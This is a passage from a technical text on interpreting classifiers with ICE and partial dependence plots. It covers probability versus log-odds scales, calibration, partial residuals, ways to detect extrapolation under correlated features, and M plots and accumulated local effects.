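A regression model predicts in the units of the outcome, so the vertical axis needs little thought. A classifier's prediction can be plotted as a class label, a probability, log-odds or a class score, and the choice can make the curves look very different.

Labels are the worst choice. A two-class classifier usually predicts "yes" when the probability passes a threshold such as 0.5. A feature that raises someone's probability from 0.51 to 0.99 then has no visible effect, while one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the plotted value from 0 to 1. Every ICE curve is flat at 0 or 1 except where it jumps between them. The average of the curves is the share of people above the threshold, which is worth plotting only if someone acts on the labels alone. The ICEbox package stops with an error if the model returns labels instead of probabilities, according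 to its source code (*R/ice.R*).

Probabilities are the easiest scale to understand, but they can't go below 0 or above 1. Log-odds have no such limits. They are 0 at a probability of 0.5, negative below it and positive above it. Logistic regression and most boosted classifiers add up their features' contributions in log-odds, so additive effects look additive on that scale. A random forest averages the votes or probabilities of its trees rather than adding contributions in log-odds.

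### The same effect on two scales

Suppose three people have log-odds of −2, 0 and 2, and a feature adds 2 to each.

| Person | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | +0.29 |

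In log-odds, the three ICE curves are parallel. In probability, the third person's curve is much flatter because it starts close to 1. On that scale, by the usual test of whether the curves are parallel, the feature interacts with whatever makes the third person different. Curves can also be parallel in probability but not in log-odds. If a model adds 0.10 to everyone's probability, the log-odds rise by 1.21 for someone who starts at 0.05 and by only 0.40 for someone who starts at 0.45.

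Some patterns don't depend on the scale. Converting probabilities to log-odds never changes which of two predictions is higher, so curves that cross on one scale cross at the same place on the other, flat curves stay flat, and rising curves still rise. If some people's curves rise while others fall or stay flat, the model contains an interaction on either scale. If the curves all rise but fan out, the analyst should check the other scale before reporting an interaction.

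Fox and Weisberg give an example of an interaction that no change of scale can remove. They fitted a logistic regression to data on 1,421 psychology students, 597 of whom were willing to volunteer for an experiment. In this model, each extra point of neuroticism changes the log-odds of volunteering by

0.111 − 0.0086 · extraversion

The effect is positive for students who score below about 13 on extraversion and negative for those above. Fox and Weisberg also point out that on the probability scale, the shape of a slice curve can depend on the values at which the other features are fixed, even without an interaction in the formula. The caption of a slice plot on the probability scale therefore needs to give those values, even for an additive model.

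### Averaging before or after the conversion

The bottom row of the table shows a second problem, which is that averaging before converting between scales gives a different result from averaging after. The average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.79, which is a rise from 0 to about 1.31 in log-odds, although the feature adds 2 to every person's log-odds. Similarly, the average log-odds of 2 convert to a probability of 0.88, while the true average probability is 0.79.

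According to the model, 79% of the group would be positive if everyone had the feature, which is what a hospital planning its capacity would want to know. The 2 is the shift in each person's log-odds. The 0.88 is the probability only for a person with average log-odds. Readers can easily mistake it for an average risk when an axis is spaced in log-odds but labelled with probabilities, which is the default in Fox and Weisberg's software.

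The average probability and the average log-odds can move in opposite directions. Suppose one person's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and another's falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The average probability rises from 0.30 to 0.36, but the average log-odds fall by about 0.42, because the second person's change is larger in log-odds than the first's.

Software often makes this choice by default, sometimes without notice. ICEbox converts each curve to the chosen scale before averaging. By default, scikit-learn plots probabilities if the model provides them. For two-class boosted trees, however, its shortcut for trees normally plots the average in log-odds when the average appears alone, and adding ICE curves switches the plot to probabilities. For one family of boosted classifiers, the shortcut also omits the ensemble's starting constant. If 10% of the training rows are positive, that constant is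 about −2.2, so a height of 0 on the plot corresponds to a probability of 0.10, not 0.50.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the analyst draws one curve per class. On the probability scale, the curves add up to 1 at every value of the feature, so a rise in one always comes with a fall in another. With two classes, the second curve is a mirror image of the first and can be left out.

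The older convention is a centred class score. For class k out of K, Greenwell gives it as

score of class k = log p_k − (log p_1 + … + log p_K) / K

He used it for a support vector machine that classifies 150 irises into three species from their measurements, and drew one heatmap of petal length and width for each species. He then showed how to plot the average probability of one species instead.

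With more than two classes, the score isn't the log-odds of one class against the rest, although Greenwell describes it as a way to see how a class's log-odds depend on the features. If the probabilities of three classes change from 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, the first class's probability stays the same, but its score rises from 0.46 to 1.09 because the third class has become so unlikely. The difference between two classes' scores is easier to interpret, since it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For most readers, a row of probability plots with the same vertical axis is clearer.

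With two classes, the formula reduces to half the log-odds:

log p − ½ · [log p + log(1 − p)] = ½ · log[p / (1 − p)]

ICEbox plots this quantity as "centered log-odds", so the gain of 2 in the three-person example would appear as a gain of 1. The curve also depends on which class is plotted. The randomForest package's plotting function uses the first class unless the user names one, as Debian's copy of the code, *partialPlot.R*, shows. So if the classes are "No" and "Yes", a feature that increases the risk will produce a falling curve by default.

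### Diabetes and heart disease

Goldstein and colleagues used centred log-odds for a random forest that predicts diabetes. The data cover 332 Pima Indians, 109 of whom had a diagnosis. The forest used seven features and had an out-of-bag error of 22%, compared with 33% for always predicting no diabetes. The ICE curves all start at zero and show how the predicted log-odds change with triceps skin thickness, a proxy for obesity.

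The average curve rises, as expected. However, many people with thick skin have flat curves, while the curves of others with similar measurements rise much more. The slopes vary most just above a thickness of 30. Since flat curves are flat on every scale, the choice of log-odds didn't create this interaction. The size of the effect is harder to judge because a rise of 1 on this axis could mean going from a probability of 0.12 to 0.50 or from 0.88 to 0.98, and centring has removed the starting points needed to distinguish the two. The highest curves belong mainly to younger people, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that the predictions for these people at high thickness are extrapolations.

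*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) uses the probability scale for a random forest that predicts coronary artery disease, fitted to 1,189 records from five hospital systems. One feature is ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise that can indicate a poor blood supply to the heart. The average predicted risk rises slowly up to a depression of 2 mm, then steeply, and levels off near 0.7 above 3 mm.

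The plateau could mean that depression beyond 3 mm makes no further difference, or it could be an effect of the probability scale. If the forest is already almost certain about most patients, their probabilities have little room to rise, and an average of 0.7 could come from 70% of patients near 1 and 30% near 0. The individual curves help to decide between these explanations. Here they vary widely, and some are U-shaped while others only rise, a difference that would remain in log-odds. The forest was fitted without separate test data, so the example demonstrates the plots but isn't evidence about heart disease.

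### Calibration, reweighting and certainty

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the people with a predicted probability of 0.3 are positive. Poor calibration distorts curves even when the model ranks people correctly. If an overconfident model doubles all the log-odds, a feature that really raises someone's probability from 0.27 to 0.73 will seem to raise it from 0.12 to 0.88. An analyst who wants the pattern in the data can estimate a correction on held-out rows and apply it to each prediction before averaging. For an audit, the uncorrected curve is the right one if people will use the uncorrected predictions.

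Class reweighting miscalibrates predicted probabilities in a predictable way. When positive cases are rare, analysts often give them more weight or copy them until the classes are balanced. If 5% of the original rows are positive, balancing multiplies the odds by 19, which adds about 2.94 to the log-odds. An increase in risk from 0.05 to 0.10 then appears as an increase from 0.50 to 0.68, which is 18 percentage points instead of 5.

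In an ideal logistic regression, reweighting changes only the intercept, so the log-odds curve keeps its shape and subtracting 2.94 from every predicted log-odds restores the probabilities. Breheny and Burchett mention the same intercept bias in case-control studies, where researchers deliberately recruit many cases. Reweighting may also change the shape of the curve that a flexible model learns. *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2023) warns that oversampling can lead to overfitting and that undersampling discards information. It proposes measuring how much balancing changes the partial dependence curves and weighing that change against the gain in performance.

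Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 cause no problems on the probability scale, but their log-odds are infinite. Such probabilities are common in random forests, where all the trees can vote the same way. Software has to replace them to plot log-odds, and the replacement can dominate the plot. In a forest of 500 trees, a single vote for "yes" gives a probability of 0.002 and a centred score of −3.1. If that tree also votes "no", the probability becomes 0. ICEbox replaces the 0 with half the smallest positive probability in the plot. If that smallest probability is 0.002, the score becomes −3.5. The randomForest function instead uses machine epsilon, about 2 · 10⁻¹⁶, and the score drops to −18.

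One vote out of 500 has then moved that person's score by 15. If the same change happens to a tenth of the rows at one grid value, the average curve falls by 1.5, which is more than the whole effect in the three-person example. An analyst who sees a sudden drop in such a plot should redraw it in probabilities or try a different replacement value.

### Partial residuals for yes/no outcomes

When the outcome is 0 or 1, there are several ways to measure how far it lies from a predicted probability p. The response residual is simply y − p. The working residual converts this difference to the log-odds scale:

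working residual = (y − p) / [p · (1 − p)]

The deviance residual is the square root of −2 times the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, with a minus sign if the outcome was 0.

| Predicted p | Outcome | Response | Working | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | +0.88 | +8.4 | +2.1 |
| 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
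| 0.98 | 1 | +0.02 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.98 | 0 | −0.98 | −55.6 | −2.8 |

A partial residual is again the height of the curve plus the residual. Response residuals belong on a probability plot and working residuals on a log-odds plot. On both plots, the points form two bands, one above the curve for people with outcome 1 and one below it for people with outcome 0. The bands appear even if the model is perfect, because there are only two possible residuals for each predicted probability. No point lies on the curve, so readers can't judge the fit by how closely the points follow it.

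A smoother, which draws a line through the local average of the points, solves this problem. If the predicted probability p is correct, a share p of the people have a working residual of 1/p and the rest have −1/(1 − p), so the average is

p · 1/p − (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 1 − 1 = 0

The smooth line should therefore follow the model's curve, apart from noise. This requires an ordinary smoother. At p = 0.12, a robust smoother would ignore the few positive cases as outliers and follow the lower band.

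Landwehr, Pregibon and Shoemaker proposed partial residual plots for logistic regression in 1984. They added the working residuals to the feature's fitted line, then smoothed the points to show the true shape of the feature's effect. Fienberg and Gong (1983) explained why this works in their *Comment on "Graphical Methods for Assessing Logistic Regression Models"*. For small errors, the average working residual is close to the true log-odds minus the fitted log-odds, so adding it to the line approximately recovers the true effect.

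They also constructed a case where it fails. The true log-odds follow the curve log(1 + z) for z between 0 and 50, and the model fits a straight line. At z = 50, the true probability is 0.981 and the fitted one is 0.997. This small difference means that outcomes of 0 are about six times as common as the model predicts. Each has a huge negative residual, so the smoothed points end up roughly three times as far below the line as they should. In data on 306 breast cancer patients, Fienberg and Gong redrew the smooth lines for ten random resamples of the patients. The shapes for age and year of surgery hardly changed, while the line for the number of lymph nodes varied widely at the upper end, where there were few patients.

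Visreg uses deviance residuals for logistic regression. They are less extreme than working residuals, which makes outliers easier to compare, but they don't average zero even when the model is correct. At p = 0.12, their average is about −0.2, so a smooth line through them would be slightly too low. Working residuals are better for judging the shape of an effect. Breheny and Burchett use the log-odds plot to check a model of low birth weight and a probability plot to explain it to non-statisticians. In the probability plot, they replace the points with small marks along the top edge for positive outcomes and along the bottom for negative ones.

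The guide *logistic regression diagnostics* simulates 100 observations in which one feature has a curved effect, then fits a logistic regression that omits the curve. The ordinary residuals form two bands with only a hint of a trend, but the smoothed partial residuals clearly show the missing curve.

Working residuals are often too unstable for forests and other black-box classifiers. A positive outcome with a predicted probability of 0.002 has a residual of 500, and one with a predicted probability of 0 has no finite residual. Binned response residuals, which the same guide recommends as an alternative, avoid this problem. The analyst divides the feature's range into bins and averages y − p in each, using held-out or out-of-bag predictions. If a bin contains 50 people with a predicted probability of 0.20 and 15 of them are positive, the average residual is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10. Its standard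 error is about 0.06, so the result in this one bin could easily be chance, but positive averages in several neighbouring bins would suggest that the model's predictions are too low in that range.

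## Detecting extrapolation

Residuals exist only for feature combinations that occur in the data. Partial dependence and ICE curves also rely on predictions for combinations that don't occur, and residuals can't be used to check those predictions.

Both plots pair every grid value with every row, so 1,000 rows and 100 grid values make 100,000 queries. At most about 1,000 of these describe an actual row, though many of the others may be close to one. In the four-row example, four of the 16 queries leave the row unchanged and four more match a different row (row A with x1 set to 2 is the same as row B). The other eight pair x1 with a value of x2 that never occurs near it.

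Some combinations of predictor values are missing from the training data because they are impossible. *ggRandomForests* (2016), which describes an R package for random forests, calls partial dependence an extrapolation operation and gives body mass index (BMI) as an example. If a model uses height, weight and BMI, the partial dependence calculation for BMI varies it while keeping height and weight fixed, producing combinations that no person could have. Leaving one of the three out of the model avoids this. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, is more concerned about combinations that are plausible but missing from the training data. Analysts can't identify these by common sense, so they need other checks.

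### The supposed independence assumption

According to the scikit-learn user guide, partial dependence and ICE plots both assume that the plotted feature is independent of the other features. Recent papers that use the plots repeat this, including *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) and *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), which attributes the assumption to the calculation itself. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* calls the independence assumption the biggest issue with the plots, but explains that the calculation treats the other features the same way whether or not they are correlated with the plotted one.

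The chapter is right about the calculation. A partial dependence curve is an average of predictions, which can be computed for any data, and an ICE curve doesn't involve a distribution at all. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, proves that for a linear regression without interactions, both curves are straight lines whose slope is the feature's coefficient, however strongly the features are correlated.

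The model's predictions can fail outside the data support. *Model Interpretation* (2018) says this should be less of a problem for parametric models, as long as there are enough data to estimate them well. The four rows aren't enough, because the additive regression from the section on partial residuals, 16 − 2·x1 − 6·x2, and the original model with its product term both miss every outcome by exactly 1, but at x1 = 4 and x2 = 0 the first predicts 8 and the second predicts 18.

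Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the centred partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of the model. If the features are dependent, the sum can be a poor summary. In simulations where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, it still reproduced the predictions of boosted trees and random forests well (R² of 0.885 and 0.905), but did much worse for neural networks and support vector machines (0.541 and 0.623). Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but didn't directly test, that this is because a tree can only predict the values in its leaves, while a smooth function can keep rising or falling where there is no data.

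### How models fill the gaps

Trees make a different kind of mistake. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was x1 plus a little noise, so x2 had no effect. They drew 200 points with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2, fitted a random forest, and repeated this 100 times. The forests' predictions depended on x1 among the data points, as they should, but also depended on x2 in the empty corners.

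This happens because a tree covers an empty corner by extending a leaf from a neighbouring region that contains data, and which region it extends depends on the feature the tree happened to split on. Two tiny trees for the four rows show the effect. One splits only on whether x1 is above 2.5, and the other only on x2.

| Combination | Tree that splits on x1 | Tree that splits on x2 | Average of both |
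|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 or 2, x2 = 0 (rows A and B) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| x1 = 3 or 4, x2 = 1 (rows C and D) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x1 = 1 or 2, x2 = 1 (never occurs) | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| x1 = 3 or 4, x2 = 0 (never occurs) | 3 | 13 | 8 |

The two trees make the same prediction for every row of data, but their partial dependence curves for x1 differ. The curve falls from 13 to 3 for the tree that splits on x1 and is flat at 8 for the tree that splits on x2. For a forest with equal numbers of each tree, it falls from 10.5 to 5.5.

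Neural networks are also unreliable in these corners because their predictions vary much more from one network to the next away from the data, as Hooker and Mentch found when they trained 100 networks on data of this kind. A bend in a single network's ICE curves may therefore disappear when the analyst trains it again.

### Marking the observed values

The easiest check is to put a dot on each ICE curve at the observation's own value of the feature of interest. In the four-row example, the rising line for rows A and B has dots only at 1 and 2, and the falling line for C and D has dots only at 3 and 4, so half of each line has no dots.

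Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated this check with a simulation in which one quadrant was empty. X1 and X2 ranged from −1 to 1, but they were never both positive, and the other three quadrants were equally likely. The outcome was

Y = 10·X1² + [X2 ≥ 0] + noise

where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. They fitted a random forest to 1,000 observations and coloured the ICE curves for X1 by whether X2 was negative. The curves for observations with X2 ≥ 0 had no dots to the right of zero, but they still rose there, roughly in proportion to X1². The forest had carried the parabola over from the observations with negative X2.

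The forest was right here because the true formula is additive. But if X1 had a different effect in the empty quadrant, the training data would be the same and so would the plot. The partial dependence curve doesn't show the problem, although wherever X1 is positive, about a third of the predictions averaged into it come from the empty quadrant.

The dots also changed the interpretation of the neural network for white wine. For many low-alcohol wines, the curve falls and then rises at higher pH, but the rising part has no dots. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the rise is an extrapolation, probably driven by the upward trend among high-alcohol wines. Without the dots, a reader might have reported that low-alcohol wines are worst at a mid-range pH.

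Extrapolation can also show up in the height of a curve. If a curve leaves the range of the predictions for actual rows, it must be using combinations of feature values unlike any of them. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues (2020), the prediction function is exp(x1 + x2), and x1 and x2 never add up to more than 1, so no real observation can have a prediction above e, or about 2.72. The partial dependence curve for x1 passes this limit at about 0.72 and reaches about 3.6 at x1 = 1. A curve can also stay within the range and still use unrealistic combinations, as the flat curve at 10 in the four-row example does.

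The dot on an ICE curve marks the row's observed feature value and supports the curve only near that value. The curve may also be reliable away from the dot if the data contain similar rows there, but colouring the curves by another feature shows similarity only in that feature. With ten features, each divided into four ranges, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Even 10,000 rows would leave at least 99% of them empty.

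### Plotting pairs of features

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises checking for dependence between features before drawing any of these plots. A scatterplot of the feature of interest against every other feature shows any corners with no data and reveals curved relationships that a correlation coefficient can miss. The R package described in *vivid* (2022) arranges such scatterplots in a matrix with the two-feature partial dependence surfaces, and leaves out the parts of each surface that have no data.

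Checking features in pairs can miss extrapolation, because some combinations of three features may never occur even when every pair looks fine. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and x3 is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of any two features are equally common, so the correlations are zero and a scatterplot of any two features shows no gaps. But only four of the eight combinations of all three features ever occur. Computing partial dependence at x1 = 1 sets x1 to 1 in every row, which turns half the rows into combinations that can't occur.

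### Cutting the curves to a plausible range

Hooker and Mentch draw each ICE curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible given the observation's other features, and as a broken line elsewhere. They had simulated the data, so they knew the distribution and could use a range of two standard deviations. With real data, the analyst has to estimate the range. A simple way is to predict the feature of interest from the other features with a regression and treat values within two residual standard deviations of the prediction as plausible.

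The cut can be drastic. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of one given the other is

√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44

times its overall standard deviation, so the solid part is less than half as long as it would be for independent features. With many related features, it can shrink to almost nothing. For BMI given height and weight, it is a single point. That is an accurate result, but it leaves no curve to interpret.

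The simple regression also assumes that the plausible values form one continuous range of constant width. If they form two separate clusters, the solid line runs across the gap between them. More flexible estimates of the conditional distribution can handle this, but they need much more data as the number of features grows.

The cut curves are safer to show as individual lines than to average. In the four-row example, averaging only the solid parts would give 12, 14, 4 and 2, a steep fall that is mostly due to x2 changing from 0 to 1 between rows B and C. Hooker and Mentch warn that such an average could be strongly misleading, and Grömping explains that it moves the curve towards an M plot, which shows the average prediction among observations near each value.

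### Scoring each query

Instead of drawing a boundary by eye, the analyst can calculate how far each query is from the data. One boundary is the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would make if stretched around the data points. *Everything all at once* (2025), which deals with mixtures of pollutants, describes a score by Antonelli and Zigler for moving an observation to new values:

R = distance from the new point to the hull / distance from the old point to the new point

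Antonelli and Zigler treat values of R below 0.1 as minimal extrapolation. If row B moves from x1 = 2 to x1 = 4 while x2 stays at 0, the new point is 0.89 outside the hull and 2 away from the old point, so R is about 0.45. R depends on the units of the features, so the analyst should put them on a common scale first.

The hull can miss extrapolation because it includes any gaps between the points. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the data form an L shape, and the hull encloses half the empty quadrant. Forests and neural networks could behave in almost any way in that half, but the score would be zero. A hull is also difficult to inspect in many dimensions. The pollutant study calculated one in seven dimensions but drew it for only three pesticides.

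The distance to the nearest training rows doesn't have the problem with gaps, but it becomes less informative as features are added. With 50 mostly unrelated features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two random rows are typically about 10 apart. Moving one feature by 3 leaves a query only 3 away from its original row, so the query seems well supported even if the new value is impossible. Computing the distance from only the features related to the feature of interest helps.

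Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between features. For two standardized features with a correlation of 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. It works well when the data form a tilted oval and poorly when they are curved or L-shaped.

A density estimate can in principle fit a distribution of any shape, but Hooker and Mentch expect it to be inaccurate in high dimensions. A classifier may be more practical. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* finds unrealistic feature values using a model that distinguishes real rows from synthetic ones. An analyst could similarly train a classifier to distinguish the original rows from the modified copies used to compute a partial dependence curve. Copies that it confidently classifies as modified are probably outside the data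 support. If it can't separate the two groups, the copies may be well supported by the data or the classifier may be too weak.

Selbæk and Hammer suggest a check that doesn't require estimating the features' distribution. It gives each centred partial dependence curve a weight, chosen by least squares so that the weighted sum of the curves matches the model's predictions. If the features are independent, the weighted sum shouldn't match the predictions on held-out data better than the unweighted sum does. In the simulations with a correlation of 0.85, weighting raised R² by 59% for neural networks but by only 4% for random forests. For forests, the change was slightly negative even with independent features, so the analyst has to know what change is normal for each type of model. The check can also miss extrapolation. In the four-row example, the curve for x1 is flat and the best weight for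 the x2 curve is exactly 1, so weighting changes nothing, even though half the queries are extrapolations.

### Comparing different learners

If several models fit the data about equally well but extrapolate differently, comparing their curves may reveal the extrapolation without any measure of distance. Grömping's simulation shows how large the differences can be. She generated 2,000 observations of two normally distributed features, one with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The outcome followed a linear formula with an interaction, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. She did this for correlations of −0.9, 0 and 0.9 between the features.

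She then fitted four models: a linear regression with the correct formula, one without the interaction, and two random forests of 1,000 trees each. Each split considered one randomly chosen feature in the first forest and both features in the second. Because she knew the true formula, she could measure each model's mean squared error over a full rectangular grid of feature values, including the empty corners.

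| Model | Training R², correlation −0.9 | Grid error, correlation −0.9 | Grid error, correlation 0 | Grid error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct linear model | 96.2% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Linear model without interaction | 94.4% | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| Forest, one feature per split | 95.3% | 336 | 84 | 175 |
| Forest, both features per split | 95.3% | 133 | 32 | 78 |

At a correlation of −0.9, the two forests have the same training R², but one's grid error is two and a half times the other's. An error of 336 means that predictions are typically off by about 18, or nine times the standard deviation of the noise. The linear model without the interaction fits the training data worse than either forest but is far more accurate over the grid. A flat curve also doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature, because someone can alter the model's behaviour away from the data without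 changing its ordinary predictions.

The grid errors exaggerate the effect on a partial dependence curve, because the grid gives its extreme corners as much weight as its centre, whereas the curve gives more weight to common values of the remaining features. The grid's equal weighting is also why the forests' errors are considerable even without correlation. Even so, at a correlation of −0.9, about 35% of the curve's queries on a quantile grid fall outside the ellipse that contains 99% of the data.

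Grömping's ICE plot for the less accurate forest shows how those queries affected the average. The dots tend to lie on short stretches where the curves rise slightly, and outside these stretches the curves fall. At any given value, only a minority of the curves are rising, so the partial dependence curve is almost flat, although the true average effect is a steady rise. She recommends always plotting partial dependence with ICE curves and dots.

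Grömping found a milder disagreement in data on the fuel economy of 392 cars, where horsepower and engine displacement have a correlation of 0.90. A random forest and a linear model with interactions both explained about 88% of the variance, but their partial dependence curves for horsepower differed. She says this is likely because the forest's ICE curves are flat for extreme combinations, such as high horsepower with a small engine, while the linear model's interaction terms make large contributions there.

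Analysts can extend the comparison to many models. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) computes partial dependence curves for every model in a Rashomon set, a collection of models that perform almost equally well. It concludes that where the curves diverge, the data don't contain enough information to determine the effect.

Comparing predictions for individual queries is better than comparing only the average curves, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. In the four-row example, the original model, the additive regression and the model that ignores x2 predict 18, 8 and 2 for the query x1 = 4, x2 = 0. This comparison works with any number of features, but models can also disagree inside the data support, for instance if one is too simple to follow a real bend.

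Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because similar models can extrapolate in the same way. Ten forests built from the same two kinds of tree in equal numbers would all predict 8 in the empty corners of the four-row example, but their agreement would reflect how forests extrapolate more than what the missing data would have shown. The comparison should therefore include models that extrapolate differently, such as a forest, a neural network and a regression with interactions.

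## Choosing a curve when features are correlated

If extrapolation makes a partial dependence curve unreliable, the analyst can use an M plot or ALE curve instead. Both use predictions only at or near actual observations. Another option is stratified partial dependence, which has a separate curve for each group of similar observations. When features are correlated, all of these curves can differ from the same model's partial dependence curve in direction as well as size.

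### Averaging over nearby observations

An M plot shows the average prediction among observations whose feature of interest is near each value. If u again stands for the remaining features, its height is

M(x1) = E[f(x1, u) | x1]

To estimate it, the analyst averages the predictions for rows with similar x1, or draws a smooth line through the predictions plotted against x1. In the four-row example, each value of x1 occurs once, so the M plot consists of the four predictions, 12, 14, 4 and 2, none of which is an extrapolation.

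The M in "M plot" stands for "marginal", but some software, including the R package gbm, uses "marginal plot" to mean a partial dependence plot (Apley and Zhu, 2016, *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*).

Between x1 = 2 and x1 = 3, the M plot falls by 10. Of this, 2 comes from x1, because raising x1 from 2 to 3 lowers the prediction from 6 to 4 when x2 is 1. The other 8 comes from x2, which changes from 0 to 1 between rows B and C and lowers the prediction from 14 to 6 at x1 = 2. Because the M plot for x1 mixes the two effects, it can show an effect for a feature that the model ignores. If the prediction function were 15 − 10·x2, the M plot for x1 would still fall from 15 to 5.

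Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, since it also happens when someone regresses an outcome on one feature and leaves out a correlated one. *Model Interpretation* shows that if a regression model predicts the true average outcome, its M plot is the same curve as a smooth line through the observed outcomes plotted against x1. An analyst could draw that line without fitting a black-box model.

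M plots are unsuitable for isolating one feature's effect, and Grömping, who knows of no scientific recommendation for them, includes them only as an example of an unsuitable tool. But for someone who knows only a home's floor area and wants to predict its price, the M plot gives the right number, because it accounts for how many rooms a home of that size usually has.

### Accumulating local differences

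Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, as a way to stay near the data without mixing in the effects of correlated features. An ALE curve averages changes in predictions instead of the predictions themselves. The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the range of the feature of interest into intervals. Apley and Zhu place the boundaries at quantiles, so that each interval contains about the same number of observations.
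2. For each observation, predict once with the feature at the upper end of its interval and once with the feature at the lower end. Keep the remaining features at their own values, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Starting from zero, add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve has mean zero over the observations.

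If the prediction function is smooth, the result approaches an integral as the intervals become narrower:

ALE(x1) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | x1 = z] dz − constant

where z runs from the lowest observed value up to x1. The expectation uses only the values of the remaining features that occur together with x1 = z.

In the four-row example, with row A in the first interval, the calculation is short.

| Interval | Rows | Prediction at lower end | Prediction at upper end | Average difference | Sum so far |
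|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | A, B | 12 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | C | 6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | D | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The uncentred curve is 0, 2, 0, −2. Its mean over the four rows is zero, so centring doesn't change it. Only one of the eight queries, x1 = 2 with x2 = 1, uses a combination that never occurs, compared with eight of sixteen for partial dependence.

The subtraction in step 2 removes the separate effect of x2. Row C has x2 = 1 in both of its predictions, so the drop of 8 seen in the M plot cancels out. *Model Interpretation* describes an M plot as the sum of an ALE curve and "accumulated cross effects", which are the contributions of correlated features. Here the cross effects are 0, 0, −8 and −8. In an additive model, the effect of x2 cancels completely, so the ALE curve has exactly the right shape however strong the correlation is.

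This property has made ALE popular in fields where inputs are physically linked. Palar and colleagues recommend it for engineering simulations with correlated inputs. *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026) applies it to a boosted classifier because wind speed, temperature and atmospheric stability tend to change together.

### Intervals, categories and cost

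Wide intervals bring back the extrapolation that ALE is meant to avoid. With a single interval from 1 to 4, the differences in the four-row example are +6 for rows A and B and −6 for rows C and D. Their average is zero, the same as the change in the partial dependence curve. The average difference and the change in the curve match for any model, because a single interval contains all the rows.

Narrow intervals contain few rows, which makes the averages noisy. Suppose a forest's predictions jump at one value of the feature, and the size of the jump varies across rows with a standard deviation of 5. With 1,000 rows and 10 intervals, about 100 rows contribute to the average jump, so its standard error is 0.5. With 100 intervals, about 10 rows contribute and the standard error is 1.6. Because the curve is a running sum, an error in one interval also shifts the part of the curve to its right.

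Heiß and colleagues found that ALE is particularly sensitive to sample size. They mention a variant, RHALE, that chooses intervals to balance the noise from small samples against the bias from wide intervals. *DALE* (2022) uses the model's derivatives instead of the differences in its predictions between the ends of an interval. This works for neural networks but not for trees, whose derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

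Categories need an order before an analyst can compute differences between neighbours. For each pair of categories, Apley and Zhu's software measures how differently the other features are distributed, then places similar categories next to each other. If the feature interacts with others, a different order can change the heights, so the analyst should explain the choice of order in the caption.

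ALE does little to avoid unlikely feature combinations when a feature has only two categories, because every difference requires switching a row from one category to the other. In the four-row example, switching x2 in any row produces a combination that never occurs.

ALE takes much less computation than partial dependence because it needs only two predictions per row, regardless of the number of intervals. With 10,000 rows, ALE needs 20,000 predictions, while partial dependence with 100 grid values needs a million. This reduction is especially useful for tabular foundation models. With 1,000 training rows and 300 rows in the average, ALE needs one call with 600 queries. By the formula given earlier, this call takes 1.6 million units of computation, while a stacked partial dependence calculation takes 31 million.

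### Tests with a known answer

Apley and Zhu compared the curves on simulated data with two nearly identical features. They drew 200 points along the line x2 = x1 and added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each feature. The outcome was exactly

y = x1 + x2²

They fitted a regression tree and used cross-validation to choose its size, which came to 100 leaves.

The ALE curves were close to the correct straight line for x1 and parabola for x2. The partial dependence curve for x1 was much too high at low values, because the tree overestimated the outcome in the empty corner where x1 is low and x2 is high. The partial dependence curve for x2 was too low at low values because of errors in the opposite corner. The two M plots looked almost the same, since each combined the effects of both features.

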